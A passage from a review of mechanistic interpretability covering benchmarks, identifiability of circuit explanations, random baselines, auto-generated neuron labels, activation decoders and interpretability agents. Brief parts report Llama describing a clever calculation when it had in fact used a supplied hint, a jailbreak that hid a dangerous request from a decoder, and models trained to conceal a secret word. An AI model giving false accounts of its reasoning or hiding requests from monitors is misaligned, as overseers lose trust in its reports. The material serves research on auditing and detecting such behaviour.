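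In the variable track, a method has to find where a model holds a particular variable, such as the "1" that people carry in addition. For example, $17 + 25$ requires a carry and $30 + 47$ does not. If we patch the carry from the second sum into the first, the model should answer 32 instead of 42. The score is the percentage of such patches that produce the predicted answer. These are the results for Llama-3.1 8B, averaged over layers, with the best layer in brackets:

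| What the method patches | Position of the right answer, science questions | Carry, addition |
|---|---|---|
| Directions from distributed alignment search | 74 (84) | 52 (66) |
| Selected neurons or other standard dimensions | 69 (82) | 52 (64) |
| Selected sparse autoencoder features | 55 (67) | 41 (60) |
| The whole vector | 47 (72) | 35 (46) |

*MIB* concludes that distributed alignment search performs best and that sparse autoencoder features are no better than standard dimensions. The first conclusion has exceptions, such as the carry in Gemma, where distributed alignment search reached only 37 per cent in its best layer, compared with 45 for standard dimensions and 46 for autoencoder features. The method also has an advantage, because it trains its directions to maximise the benchmark's score, whereas the other methods in the table that select dimensions or features train only the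 selection. Testing on separate data guards against memorised examples, but not against a direction that works by activating a dormant pathway.

The 2025 BlackboxNLP competition used the same benchmark and brought clear gains in both tracks, though from very few teams. In the original results, no method located the carry in addition well. The methods may have missed it, or the models may not add by carrying. A low score doesn't show which is true, because it depends on both the proposed algorithm and the proposed location.

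## When several explanations pass the same tests

A high score can be as ambiguous as a low one, because a different algorithm or location might have scored just as well. Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if enough data of the kind they collect would determine its value. By analogy, an explanation of a network is identifiable if it is the only one that passes the tests researchers apply.

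*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives a small example. A network's input $x$ is 0 or 1. Two hidden units, A and B, each copy the input, and the output is "A or B", so it always equals $x$. Suppose we accept a circuit if it reproduces the network's output after we set every hidden unit outside it to zero. Then A alone, B alone, and A and B together all pass.

We can't decide between the circuits by choosing the smallest, because A alone and B alone are equally small. The network treats the two units identically, so any preference for one is arbitrary. We can decide between them with a richer test, in which we keep the input at 0, set one unit to 1, and check whether each circuit predicts the network's output. A circuit's prediction stays the same when we change a unit it leaves out.

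| | Passes the ablation test | Output when A is set to 1 | Output when B is set to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The network itself | | 1 | 1 |
| A alone | Yes | 1 | 0 |
| B alone | Yes | 0 | 1 |
| A and B | Yes | 1 | 1 |

Only the circuit with both units gets every prediction right. The other two would also fail Wang and colleagues' completeness criterion, since the network still works without A.

In general, let $\mathcal{E}$ be the set of explanations we are willing to consider and $\mu$ a distribution over questions about the network, such as "what is the output if we set A to 1?". The error of an explanation $e$ is

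$$L_\mu(e) = \mathbb{E}_{q\sim\mu}\big[D(q(\text{network}),\, e(q))\big]$$

where $D$ measures how far the explanation's answer is from the network's. The explanation is identifiable if exactly one member of $\mathcal{E}$ has the lowest error. When some explanations have no error at all, extra questions can only shorten the list of perfect ones. In the example we knew which questions to add. In a language model we usually don't.

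### Counting the explanations

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues trained networks so small that the team could check candidate explanations exhaustively, or nearly so. Their main example has two hidden layers of three neurons and computes XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of its two inputs, $a$ and $b$, is 1. There are many ways to build XOR from simpler logic gates, including "$a$ or $b$, but not both" and "$a$ without $b$, or $b$ without $a$".

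They first searched for circuits by running every subnetwork by itself and keeping the ones that gave the right answer on all the test data. They found 85 circuits. Then they tried to interpret each neuron in these circuits as a logic gate, and required the gate's value to match the neuron's activation given the gates before it. The circuits had 535.8 consistent interpretations on average, or 45,543 in total.

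They also started with two algorithms for XOR and looked for groups of neurons that could hold the intermediate values. Both algorithms reached an interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) of 1, and together they fitted the network in 159 different ways.

No network had exactly one interpreted circuit, and larger networks had far more explanations. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median count rose from 38 to 910,000 when the search began with circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 when it began with algorithms.

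These totals probably exaggerate the problem. Two circuits that differ by one idle connection are counted separately, and two locations may be counted separately even if one layer just passes a value to the next. XOR also has only four possible inputs, apart from some added noise, which leaves a lot of freedom in how to interpret a neuron. When Méloux and colleagues trained networks on several logic gates at once, the number of explanations fell as the number of gates rose from one to four, presumably because the networks had less spare capacity. Language models do many things at once, which may constrain them further.

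But nobody has shown that the problem disappears in larger networks. Méloux and colleagues also trained a network with two layers of 128 neurons, followed by three layers of three neurons, to tell handwritten zeros from ones. The small final part alone contained 3,209 working circuits. Each still works when we attach it to all of the earlier layers, so the full network has at least that many.

### Maps that do the network's work

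Distributed alignment search rotates a layer's activations before swapping part of them. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what happens if any reversible function can take the place of the rotation. The definition of causal abstraction allows this. They proved that every algorithm for a task then matches every network that performs the task, provided five assumptions hold:

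- The possible inputs are countable, as they are for text.
- Different inputs always produce different activations, so no layer loses information.
- At every layer, each possible output has some activations that would produce it.
- The network has enough layers and neurons to match the order of the algorithm's steps.
- The network gives the right answers.

The result depends mainly on the second and third assumptions. Because the activations identify the input, the map can recover the input and compute the algorithm's variables itself. After the swap, it can produce activations that make the remaining layers give the same answer as the algorithm. The network then passes the test for an algorithm that may be unrelated to how it computes its answers. The algorithm and the network must still agree on ordinary inputs, but the theorem makes the claim about the steps in between empty.

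An existence proof like this doesn't establish whether gradient descent can find such a map, so Sutter and colleagues trained some. They used Pythia models with 31 to 410 million parameters and the task with Mary and John. Their algorithm has one intermediate variable, which records whether the giver is the first or second person named. Using a small neural network as a flexible map, they reached an IIA of 100 per cent on models with random weights. These models can't do the task, so the theorem doesn't cover them, and the map must have supplied the missing computation.

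Linear maps gave more sensible results. In the 410-million-parameter model, their score roughly followed the model's own accuracy during training and came close to 100 per cent only at the end of training. The most flexible map scored almost perfectly from the start, although the model only began to learn the task after about 3,000 training steps.

The choice of map also changed conclusions about where the network holds the two pairwise checks. On the matching task from Geiger and colleagues' experiments, linear maps did much worse in the third layer than in the earlier ones, which looks like evidence that the checks are in the early layers. Flexible maps did almost perfectly in all three layers, so their results don't favor the early ones.

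The most useful result for practice comes from Sutter and colleagues, who found that a flexible map had low IIA on names that were not in the map's training data. The map had apparently learned facts about particular names. Testing on new names takes little extra effort, and a high score from a flexible map should count for very little without such a test.

### Dead salmon

In 2009, neuroscientists scanned a dead salmon's brain while showing the fish photographs of people in social situations. An analysis that was standard at the time found parts of the brain that seemed to respond to the emotions in the photographs, because it tested many small regions without correcting for those that would pass by chance.

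*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* collects cases in which interpretability methods find plausible structure in networks with random weights. Adebayo and colleagues showed in 2018 that saliency maps can look reasonable even for a randomised model. That same year, Conneau and colleagues used probes to recover linguistic properties from random sentence representations. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) reports that sparse autoencoders yield apparently interpretable features even from untrained transformers. Sutter and colleagues' experiments show that causal methods can have the same problem.

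The natural remedy is to run the same analysis on many random networks and compare. If the trained network scores $T$ and random network $b$ scores $T_b$, then with $B$ random networks

$$p = \frac{1 + \#\{b : T_b \ge T\}}{B+1}$$

Twenty random networks are enough for a $p$ below the usual threshold of 0.05, if all of them score lower than the trained one.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* applies this test to three probing experiments, using 100 random networks for each. In the first, probes predicted from BERT's activations whether a film review was positive. Probes on every layer did much better than guessing, but none did significantly better than probes on the random versions of BERT. In the second, probes identified parts of speech, and only those on the middle layers did better than probes on the random networks.

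The third experiment examined a well-known claim that language models represent the locations of places. Probes on Pythia-160M predicted latitude and longitude from the activations on place names. They explained about 45 per cent of the variance before the first layer, when the model has only looked up a vector for each token. With random weights in the layers, this fell to about 38 per cent by the last layer. In the trained model it rose slightly, and the two models clearly differed by the final layers. The trained layers therefore add some geographic information, but comparing the probes with guessing would greatly overstate how much.

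The salmon analogy is a little unfair to probes because a random transformer's activations still depend on the words and so contain information about the text, whereas a dead salmon's brain contains no information about photographs. A probe that detects the word "terrible" in a random network has found real information, but this doesn't show that the network computed the sentiment. The first experiment also doesn't rule out that BERT computes sentiment, since BERT's advantage over the random networks grew in the later layers, though it didn't reach significance.

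### Two accounts of the same network

We know that a random network has no learned mechanism to find. It is harder to know what to think when a trained network clearly has one and careful researchers disagree about what it is. This happened with small networks, with only one hidden layer, that learn to combine permutations of five objects. There are 120 such permutations, each a way of rearranging the objects. The network receives two permutations and has to name the single permutation that has the same effect as doing one after the other.

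Chughtai, Chan and Nanda proposed in 2023 that these networks multiply matrices. Mathematicians can represent each permutation $x$ by a matrix $\rho(x)$ so that multiplying matrices corresponds to combining permutations. On this account, the network looks up $\rho(x)$ and $\rho(y)$, multiplies them in the hidden layer, and gives each possible answer $z$ the score

$$\mathrm{tr}\big(\rho(x)\,\rho(y)\,\rho(z)^{-1}\big)$$

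This is the sum of the diagonal entries of the product, and it is highest for the right answer.

In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) trained the same kind of network and found no sign of matrix multiplication, apart from a trivial case with one-by-one matrices. They concluded that each neuron checks one fact about the answer, such as whether the object in position 1 ends up in position 5. If the first permutation moves that object to position 4, the second must move it from position 4 to position 5. The neuron receives one number that depends on where the first permutation sends position 1, and another that depends on which position the second permutation sends to 5. These numbers cancel exactly when the two positions are the same. If they don't cancel, the neuron can help rule out every answer that puts the object in position 5. The set of all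 permutations that move the object in position 1 to position 5 is an example of a coset.

Stander and colleagues found that nearly all the neurons took almost constant values on the cosets of some subgroup, and that removing the few that didn't left accuracy unchanged in 126 of 128 networks. They argued that most of the evidence for matrix multiplication fitted their account equally well. For example, the network's logits correlate with the trace formula, but so does the number of cosets that the right answer and a candidate answer share.

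They also predicted the effects of three interventions, and the results matched all three predictions. Exchanging the network's representations of the two inputs should ruin its performance. Flipping the sign of one representation should also ruin it, because the numbers would no longer cancel, while flipping both should do no harm.

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, then repeated the interventions on networks that add numbers modulo 53. Because 53 is prime, there are no cosets that a network could use, so the coset account can't be correct for these networks, yet the results went in the same directions.

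| Intervention | Accuracy on permutations, Stander and colleagues | Accuracy on addition modulo 53, Wu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.99% | 99.55% |
| Exchange the two inputs' representations | 1% | 3.85% |
| Flip the sign of one | 0% | 0% |
| Flip the sign of both | 100% | 99.69% |
| Add noise that averages 1 | 88% | 49.80% |
| Add noise that averages −1 | 98% | 83.17% |

The coset account could have failed the interventions, but passing them was weak evidence for it, because networks that use a different algorithm pass too. Stander and colleagues also found that the network's loss fell when they replaced the neurons' nonlinear function with the absolute value, which they thought matrix multiplication would not predict. But the same replacement also lowered the loss in the networks that add modulo 53.

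Wu and colleagues found that both earlier accounts had described the individual neurons correctly. The matrices $\rho(x)$ do occur in the weights, but each neuron uses them only to move certain vectors around. In the most common case there are five of these vectors, evenly spaced in four dimensions, and every permutation just shuffles them. If $\mathcal{B}$ is this set of vectors and $a$ is a fixed vector, the neurons together compute

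$$f(z) = -\sum_{b,\,b'\in\mathcal{B}} b^\top\rho(z)\,b'\;\max\!\big(0,\; b^\top\rho(x)\,a - a^\top\rho(y)\,b'\big)$$

Each pair $(b, b')$ has its own neuron or small group of neurons. Since $\rho(x)$ can only turn $b$ into one of five vectors, the term $b^\top\rho(x)\,a$ has at most five values, one for each coset, which is the pattern Stander and colleagues saw. The new account also explains a puzzling result from the first paper, that networks learn some matrix representations more often than others of the same size. One four-dimensional representation needs five vectors and therefore at least 25 neurons, while another needs ten vectors and at least 100.

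To check their account, Wu and colleagues turned it into a program that proves a minimum accuracy for a network without trying every input. The program took 0.75 seconds on average, compared with 2.20 seconds for trying every input. It proved an accuracy of at least 95 per cent for 45 of 100 networks, but it proved nothing for about half of the 100. Wu and colleagues found that many of the networks in that half deviated from the proposed mechanism. A similar program based on cosets proved nothing for any network. This doesn't refute the coset account, because someone else might have written a better program from it.

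The reconciliation is partial, and Wu and colleagues claim to understand only about half of the networks. Still, it is encouraging that more detailed study resolved much of a dispute that the original tests could not settle. The two accounts conflicted mainly because each was incomplete, and neither explained how the neurons worked together.

### Narrowing the field

One response to Sutter and colleagues' theorem is to allow only linear maps, which blocks the proof and is a reasonable default. According to *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025), nobody had found a causal variable with a non-linear representation in a pretrained large language model, although small recurrent networks do have such variables. This supports the restriction less than it seems to, because researchers who search only with linear maps would miss a non-linear variable.

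Linear maps don't guarantee a unique explanation either. Suppose a network keeps three numbers in separate units and adds them in one step, so that $h = (a, b, c)$ and $y = h_1 + h_2 + h_3$. To test whether it first computes $a+b$, we patch the component along $(1,1,0)/\sqrt{2}$ from $6+1+2$ into $2+3+4$. The activations change from $(2,3,4)$ to $(3,4,4)$ and the output is 11, which matches the algorithm's result of $(6+1)+4$. But the direction $(0,1,1)/\sqrt{2}$ works equally well for an algorithm that first computes $b+c$. Both algorithms have an IIA of 1 on every pair of inputs, even though the network computes neither $a+b$ nor $b+c$ as an intermediate step.

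Random baselines are probably the most useful check for the effort they take. They would have exposed the flexible maps immediately, because those maps did as well on untrained models as on trained ones. Researchers have to choose what to randomise. Randomising the layers but keeping the trained token vectors tests whether the trained layers add anything, and randomising the whole network also tests whether the token vectors do. But a baseline can't help researchers choose between two explanations that both beat it. In the network that computes "A or B", the circuits A and B would each beat a random network by the same amount.

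Researchers can also report every explanation that passes, along with how much the result varies between datasets and random seeds. For the "A or B" network, they would report after the ablation test that either unit is enough. This works well when the list is short, but a list of 45,543 interpretations is not much use, and nobody could compile one for a large network. Criteria such as simplicity can shorten a list, but Méloux and colleagues found that sparsity still left more than one explanation. It is better to look for an intervention for which the remaining explanations predict different results, such as setting A to 1. This would also have helped with the permutation networks, where the interventions tried had similar effects on networks that could not be using cosets.

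### Comparing networks without naming the algorithm

Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, ask the easier question of whether two networks work in the same way, whatever that way is. They count two interpretations as equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other.

Their method makes variants of each network by altering components outside its circuit, which shouldn't change how it works. It then checks whether network 1 is more similar to its own variant than to network 2, where similarity means how well a linear function can turn one set of activations into the other. It does the same for network 2 and repeats both comparisons $n$ times. If a network's own variant is the closer one (or ties) in $s$ of the $2n$ comparisons, the score is

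$$1 - \left|\frac{s}{n} - 1\right|$$

With $n = 100$, there are 200 comparisons. If a network's own variant wins all of them, the score is 0 and the networks appear to work differently. If it wins 100, the score is 1 and the other network is as close as a variant would be.

Sun and Toneva first tried this on transformers they had programmed by hand to check whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 once. They wrote six versions, four based on sorting and two on counting, and made 100 variants of each. Networks with the same algorithm scored high with each other. Different sorting algorithms averaged 0.43 with each other but only 0.01 with the counting ones, so the score also reflects broad similarities between algorithms.

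On the task with Mary and John, earlier researchers had found that GPT-2 models share one circuit and Pythia models another. The average scores were 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families and 0.13 between them. If this holds up, researchers could study a small model and apply the explanation to a larger one in the same family. However, two Pythia models were unexpectedly similar to GPT-2 models, and models in one family may have similar activations for reasons unrelated to how they do this task.

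The method only partly avoids the identifiability problem, because researchers need a circuit to determine which components they can safely alter, and several circuits may pass the usual tests. The method also can't show what the shared algorithm is.

### Living with several explanations

Some people would say that none of this matters much as long as an explanation is useful. Méloux and colleagues take this view seriously and point out that the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics describe the world differently but make identical predictions. An engineer designing a bridge doesn't need to decide which is true.

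The comparison holds only when the explanations agree about the results of everything the user will do. In the "A or B" network, "A carries the input" and "B carries the input" are equally good for someone who wants to monitor the network, since either unit reveals the output. Someone who wants to switch the behaviour off will fail with either explanation, because the other unit can still produce it. So a developer who removes a component to stop a model from doing something dangerous needs to know about every pathway that could produce the behaviour.

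## Translating findings into terms people can use

Even if the developer finds every pathway, a list of units means little to a hospital or a regulator until somebody translates it into words they can understand and check.

A neuron labelled "Italian cities" might also respond to Italian food, in which case the label is wrong about when the neuron is active. The label could be right about that but misleading about the neuron's effects, if the neuron makes the word "Italy" less likely instead of more. It could also be right about both but useless to someone deciding whether to trust the model's travel advice. Researchers need new texts to check when the neuron is active, interventions to check its effects, and people doing real work to check whether the label helps them. Most published scores measure only how well a label predicts when a neuron is active.

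### Labels and their scores

Huang, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Concept Decoders*, needed descriptions of 32,768 directions in the activations of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, far too many for people to write. They used an automatic procedure that researchers also apply, with small variations, to neurons and to the features of sparse autoencoders:

1. Run the model on a large collection of texts and keep the passages on which the component is most active.
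2. Show these passages to a language model, which writes a short description of what they have in common.
3. Give the description and some new passages to another model, called the simulator, which predicts the component's activation on each token.
4. Compare the predictions with the real activations.

The usual score is the correlation between the real activations $a_i$ and the simulated ones $s_i$:

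$$r = \frac{\sum_i (a_i-\bar a)(s_i-\bar s)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (a_i-\bar a)^2\;\sum_i (s_i-\bar s)^2}}$$

Here $\bar a$ and $\bar s$ are the averages, and a perfect description scores 1. The table below uses invented numbers to compare two descriptions of the same neuron.

| Word | Real activation | Simulated from "Italian cities" | Simulated from "places in Europe" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rome | 8 | 9 | 8 |
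| Milan | 6 | 9 | 8 |
| Naples | 7 | 9 | 8 |
| Paris | 2 | 1 | 8 |
| pasta | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| table | 0 | 1 | 2 |

For "Italian cities", the averages are 4 and 5, the numerator is 72, and the score is $72/\sqrt{58\times 96} = 0.96$. For "places in Europe", the score is $42/\sqrt{58\times 48} = 0.80$, which is still high because that description is wrong about only one word, Paris. If Paris were not in the sample, the two descriptions would get the same score. The choice of new passages therefore matters a lot, and passages that almost fit the description are the most informative.

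The formula doesn't take the model's output into account. Two neurons could both have the activations in the table, while one raises the logit of "Italy" and the other lowers it. The label "Italian cities" would score 0.96 for both. If a developer switched off a neuron with that label to make the model mention Italy less often, this would work for the first neuron, but switching off the second would make the model mention Italy more often.

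Labels based on activating texts can also be too literal. In one of Huang and colleagues' examples, a hidden instruction implies that the user is male, and the user asks about hormonal imbalances. Two of the concepts active on the question have labels about the names "Jeff" and "Luis", although neither name appears. The texts that activate these concepts most strongly may well have those names in common, but in this conversation the concepts seem to represent something more like "male".

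Tigges and colleagues look first at what a neuron does in the circuits it belongs to, and only then at whether the texts that activate it have similar meanings. They also use a harder test of a description, in which a language model has to write new text that activates the neuron. Some of these texts activated their neurons more strongly than anything in a 10-billion-token collection. This is good evidence about when a neuron is active, but it isn't evidence about the neuron's effects.

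Their simulation test replaces a neuron's real activations with ones predicted from its description. The simulator only has to predict the activations, and the model's own weights then produce the neuron's effect on the output, whether or not the description mentions that effect. So this test also doesn't directly measure whether the description tells people what the neuron does to the output. A direct test would give someone the description and ask which words will become less likely when the neuron is ablated.

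### Asking a model's activations a question

A label describes one component across many texts. Someone investigating a particular conversation usually has a different kind of question, such as whether the model is assuming that the user is a woman. *LatentQA* (Pan, Chen and Steinhardt, 2024) trains a language model to answer such questions from another model's activations. To create training data with known answers, the researchers give a target model an instruction, such as to talk like a pirate, and save its activations from a short conversation. They then write questions about the activations, such as "What is the assistant's tone?". A copy of the target model, called the decoder, receives the saved activations in place of some of its own and learns to answer the questions correctly.

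Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, extended the training to about a million examples. They added yes-or-no questions about a text's properties, such as whether its sentiment is positive, and a task in which the decoder predicts the words just before or after the ones whose activations it receives. The second task needs no labels, so any text can supply examples. To insert a saved activation $v_i$ at a placeholder token with activation $h_i$, they compute

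$$h_i' = h_i + \|h_i\|\,\frac{v_i}{\|v_i\|}$$

which gives the added vector the same length as the activation already there. This lets the decoder accept activations from different layers, or the difference between two models' activations, without separate adjustments.

These decoders answer in plain language but don't show how they reached the answer. Huang and colleagues' *Predictive Concept Decoder* partly fixes this. An encoder reduces each token's activation to the 16 strongest of its 32,768 concepts, and the decoder receives only those. The encoder never receives the question, so it can't select concepts to suit a particular answer. The two learn together by predicting how a text continues, and the decoder alone then learns to answer questions about users. When an answer looks surprising, a researcher can read the labels of the concepts the decoder received.

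Sixteen concepts per token are sometimes too few for the decoder. One way of tricking Llama into giving dangerous instructions hid the request so well that the decoder rarely detected it. Removing the sixteen-concept limit at test time more than tripled the decoder's detection rate, even though it had never been trained on unrestricted activations.

### Where the answers come from

A decoder's answer can be correct without revealing anything about the target model's computation. If the activations show only that the text mentions Japan, the decoder can supply "yen" from its own training. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) tested this with six kinds of fact, including countries' currencies and athletes' sports. It compared a LatentQA decoder with an ordinary copy of the model that received the original text and no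 activations. With Llama-3.1-8B, both were right 64 per cent of the time. With Ministral-8B, the text-only copy was right 68 per cent of the time and the decoder 61 per cent.

Li and colleagues also trained a model to reconstruct the input text from the target model's activations. Answering from the reconstruction worked about as well as the LatentQA decoder for most of the six kinds of fact. The decoder may therefore be doing something similar internally, in which case its answers reflect the text the target model received but not how the model used it. In a further experiment, Li and colleagues gave the decoder information that the target model lacked, and the decoder often answered from that information.

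Decoders may be able to report a model's internal state, but many tests can't establish whether they do. A better test is to ask the decoder for information that is in the target model but in neither the text nor the decoder. Karvonen and colleagues used models that other researchers had trained to play a guessing game, in which each model gives hints about a secret word without saying it. The decoder had not been trained on activations from these models. It named the secret word 21 per cent of the time, compared with 4 per cent for the best earlier method that uses a model's internals.

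They also trained models on invented biographies of 100 people and then gave them only a name, as in "My name is Maria Silva". The decoders for three open models correctly answered questions about details such as the person's favourite food about 14 per cent of the time, compared with about 5 per cent for an untrained copy. The decoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku reached 35 per cent. The target models may be partly responsible for the errors, since they answered open questions about these people well but did hardly better than chance on yes-or-no questions.

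These results show that some of the information comes from the activations. But a decoder that is right a fifth of the time is of limited use to an auditor who doesn't already know the secret. Karvonen and colleagues warn that their decoders often guess wrong and aren't trained to express uncertainty.

Huang and colleagues tested whether their decoder could name a concept they had added to Llama's activations. They ran Llama on the message "Hi.", added a direction for one of 58 concepts, such as oceans or denim, and asked the decoder what the model was thinking about. The message gave no clue to the concept. Their decoder named a directly relevant concept much more often than a LatentQA decoder did, and more often than Llama itself did when asked. In another test, they gave Llama the answer to a question about a large prime number as a "top-secret shortcut". Llama's explanations of how it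 got the answer tended to describe a clever calculation, whereas the decoders' answers usually revealed the hint. This test is less demanding because the hint was in the text.

Answers about why a model did something are harder to check. Llama usually refuses harmful requests by citing the user's safety. When Huang and colleagues asked their decoder whether the model was more concerned about the user or itself, about half of the decoder's answers mentioned legal liability. In 48 of 50 cases, one of the most active concepts had a label about full stops, legal contexts, responsibility and future events. They describe this as independent support because a separate procedure wrote the labels. But the decoder bases its answers on those same concepts, and a concept with such a broad label might also be active on many harmless requests. They did not test whether suppressing the concept would stop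 Llama from refusing.

Another of the decoder's surprising answers has better support. Llama often answers that 9.11 is greater than 9.9, and about 30 per cent of the decoder's answers about such comparisons mentioned times and dates. Earlier researchers had found that suppressing neurons related to dates corrects the mistake. This intervention makes it believable that Llama treats the numbers partly as dates, which the decoder's answers alone would not do.

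These systems can also be hard to reproduce. *Doc2LoRA Provides Decodable Representations of Scientific Ideas* (2026) reports a failed attempt to get LatentQA working from its released code and trained decoder, although Li et al., Karvonen et al. and Huang et al. all trained versions that worked.

### Agents that explain circuits

A researcher explaining a circuit normally looks at results, forms a hypothesis and designs an experiment to test it. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) gave this job to an agent based on Claude Opus 4.1. They tested it on six circuits that people had already located and explained, including the greater-than circuit, two circuits for the task with Mary and John, and the circuit that tracks objects in boxes.

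The agent works on one component at a time. In each round it interprets the latest results, writes three to five hypotheses and requests new experiments. It can use the logit lens, attention patterns and activation patching, and write its own prompts. For instance, it replaced "gave a drink to" with "talked to" to test whether one head was specific to giving. It used about 14 tool calls over four or five rounds for each component. Claude then grouped components with similar descriptions, and GPT-5 judged which of the published descriptions each one matched.

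The agent's explanations were often, but not consistently, close to the published ones. Surprisingly, the agent did no better overall than a simpler system in which Claude received a fixed set of results and wrote its explanation in one pass. This might mean that the agent's extra experiments added little, or that agreement with published explanations is a poor measure of an explanation's quality.

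Haklay and colleagues found several reasons to doubt the measure. Without running any experiments, Claude could list the heads in GPT-2's circuit for the Mary and John task and say what each group does. One of its explanations used the term "name mover", which Wang and colleagues had invented for that circuit. Claude could also guess a mechanism much like the published one for the task with objects in boxes.

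To see how much the experiments contributed, Haklay and colleagues replaced each result with a mixture of the real result and a randomly shuffled version:

$$(1-\alpha)\times\text{real} + \alpha\times\text{shuffled}$$

Accuracy fell sharply once $\alpha$ exceeded 0.7, so it depended at least partly on the experiments. If Claude had relied only on memory, its accuracy would have stayed the same at every $\alpha$. Below 0.7, accuracy hardly changed. Claude may have been filling the gaps from memory, or the real pattern may still have been visible through the noise.

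The published explanations can also be wrong. Researchers had described head 2.6 in Pythia-160M as attending to the previous token, but the agent's experiments didn't consistently show this. When Haklay and colleagues checked 150 ordinary texts, the previous token received the most attention in only 42 per cent of cases. They also found that several heads in the circuit for objects in boxes don't consistently fit the published account, in which they fetch the right object. An agent that described these heads accurately could lose marks for contradicting the published explanation.

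Agreement with a published human explanation isn't a sound standard by itself. An agent can reach the same answer by remembering or guessing it, or a different one because it ran the better experiment. Disagreements are still useful for deciding which components to look at again.

As a partial alternative, Haklay and colleagues test whether an agent has grouped the right heads together. If two heads do the same job, exchanging their weights should hardly change the model's predictions, so they treat the size of the change as a distance between the heads. Let $p$ be a head's average distance to the others in its group and $q$ its average distance to the nearest other group. Its score is

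$$\frac{q-p}{\max(p,q)}$$

For example, a head with $p = 0.2$ and $q = 0.5$ scores 0.6. A score below zero means that the head is more like the heads in another group. These are the averages for five of the circuits:

| Task and model | Random groups | Experts' groups | Agent's groups | One-pass system's groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mary and John, GPT-2 small | −0.28 | 0.21 | 0.03 | −0.08 |
| Mary and John, Pythia-160M | −0.24 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.00 |
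| Acronyms, GPT-2 small | −0.18 | 0.16 | −0.02 | 0.00 |
| Colours of objects, GPT-2 medium | −0.28 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Objects in boxes, LLaMA-7B | −0.24 | 0.17 | −0.13 | −0.09 |

The experts' groups usually score highest, but their scores are still low, and close to zero for the colours of objects. The measure also doesn't assess the descriptions of the groups, so an agent that groups the heads perfectly could still describe every group incorrectly.

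### Right answers without experiments

Khan and colleagues avoided the problem of faulty human explanations by testing their agent, HyVE, mainly on circuits built from known programs. Two language models graded the written explanations, and the lower grade counted. Their grades agreed well with those of human raters on a sample of 17 components.

Khan and colleagues then removed HyVE's hypothesis-testing stage, so that its first hypothesis went straight into the explanation. Accuracy on the overall task fell from 83 to 69 per cent with Gemini 3.1 Pro, from 75 to 65 per cent with Claude Sonnet 4.6, and from 63 to 60 per cent with GPT-5.4. Testing improved accuracy with all three models, but they got most of their correct answers without it.

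They also gave 31 of the circuits to Claude Code, a general coding agent, without prescribing a workflow. It described the overall task correctly about 77 per cent of the time, as often as HyVE did with the same model. But it intervened on the network in only 15 cases. In 12 it only observed activations, and in the other four it worked out the task from the example inputs and outputs without loading the network. Judged by accuracy alone, the two agents' work would seem equally good.

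When HyVE did test a hypothesis, the test sometimes missed part of the claim. For example, one component detects words from a list of spam terms. HyVE suggested that the component finds spam by combining information from earlier words, then planned to patch the positions of spam words, ablate one neuron, and look for a drop in performance. A drop would suggest that the component matters for detecting spam, but not whether it uses earlier words to do so. Human raters scored the plans for a sample of components on a scale from 0 to 2, where 2 means the plan tests the whole hypothesis. GPT-5.4's plans averaged 1.71, Gemini's 1.41 and Claude's 1.24.

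The ranking changed on the Llama-3-8B circuit that adds three numbers, where Claude did best. GPT-5.4 explained six of the ten components correctly. Gemini, which was best at describing tasks in the artificial circuits, explained only one correctly and got seven wrong. It often treated a logit-lens result as evidence that a component causes the answer, even though intervening on the component had little effect. The artificial circuits averaged only two components each, so agents had fewer chances to make this mistake.

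Developers have since released stronger models than the ones in both studies, so success rates are probably higher now. Stronger models are also better at guessing, so it is now more important to check which experiments an agent ran before accepting its explanation.

### From an expert's question to a correction

The explanations that these agents produce are still for interpretability researchers. A research agenda from January 2026 proposes a system for people who know their own field and nothing about neural networks. Barez, in *Automated Interpretability-Driven Model Auditing and Control*, uses a general practitioner (GP) as the main example. A medical model advises against surgery for a 72-year-old patient, and the GP asks why. The agenda turns what should happen next into eight research questions, which form a sequence:

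1. **Generate hypotheses.** An agent lists possible mechanisms. Age may count against surgery directly, or it may activate a more general representation of risk.
2. **Localise.** The agent looks for the components that made this particular recommendation depend on age.
3. **Test the hypotheses.** It tries a young patient with many risk factors and an old patient with few, to find out whether the components respond to age or to risk.
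4. **Explain.** It tells the GP in medical terms that age raised the estimated risk of surgery and outweighed the patient's strong vital signs.
5. **Intervene.** The GP replies that age counts for too much here. The agent tries several edits on other cases, predicts their side effects, asks for approval and permanently changes the model.
6. **Verify.** It tests the changed model on new patients and on general abilities, and checks whether the model now uses date of birth in place of age.
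7. **Detect hallucinations.** It monitors the model's activations for signs that it is confidently stating something false.
8. **Test robustness.** It checks whether clever prompts or a little retraining can bring the old behaviour back.

Barez judges an explanation by whether it helps experts notice mistakes. Suppose GPs review 100 recommendations, 20 of them wrong. Without explanations, they notice 8 of the mistakes and object to 4 correct recommendations. With explanations, they notice 14 mistakes but object to 24 correct recommendations. The explanations raise the share of mistakes caught from 40 to 70 per cent but lower the share of objections that are right from 67 to 37 per cent. The agenda therefore also measures false alarms and the time experts need. These measures are much closer than a correlation between activations to the tests on real work that Doshi-Velez and Kim recommended.

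The complete system is only a proposal, though many of the individual tools exist, including decoders like LatentQA's and methods for tracing circuits and editing facts. The agenda reports no experiments in which experts caught errors with its explanations, no agent that chooses between edits, and no model that improved through a series of expert corrections. The doctor's conversations are illustrations, and the tests with planted biases and hidden triggers are still only planned.

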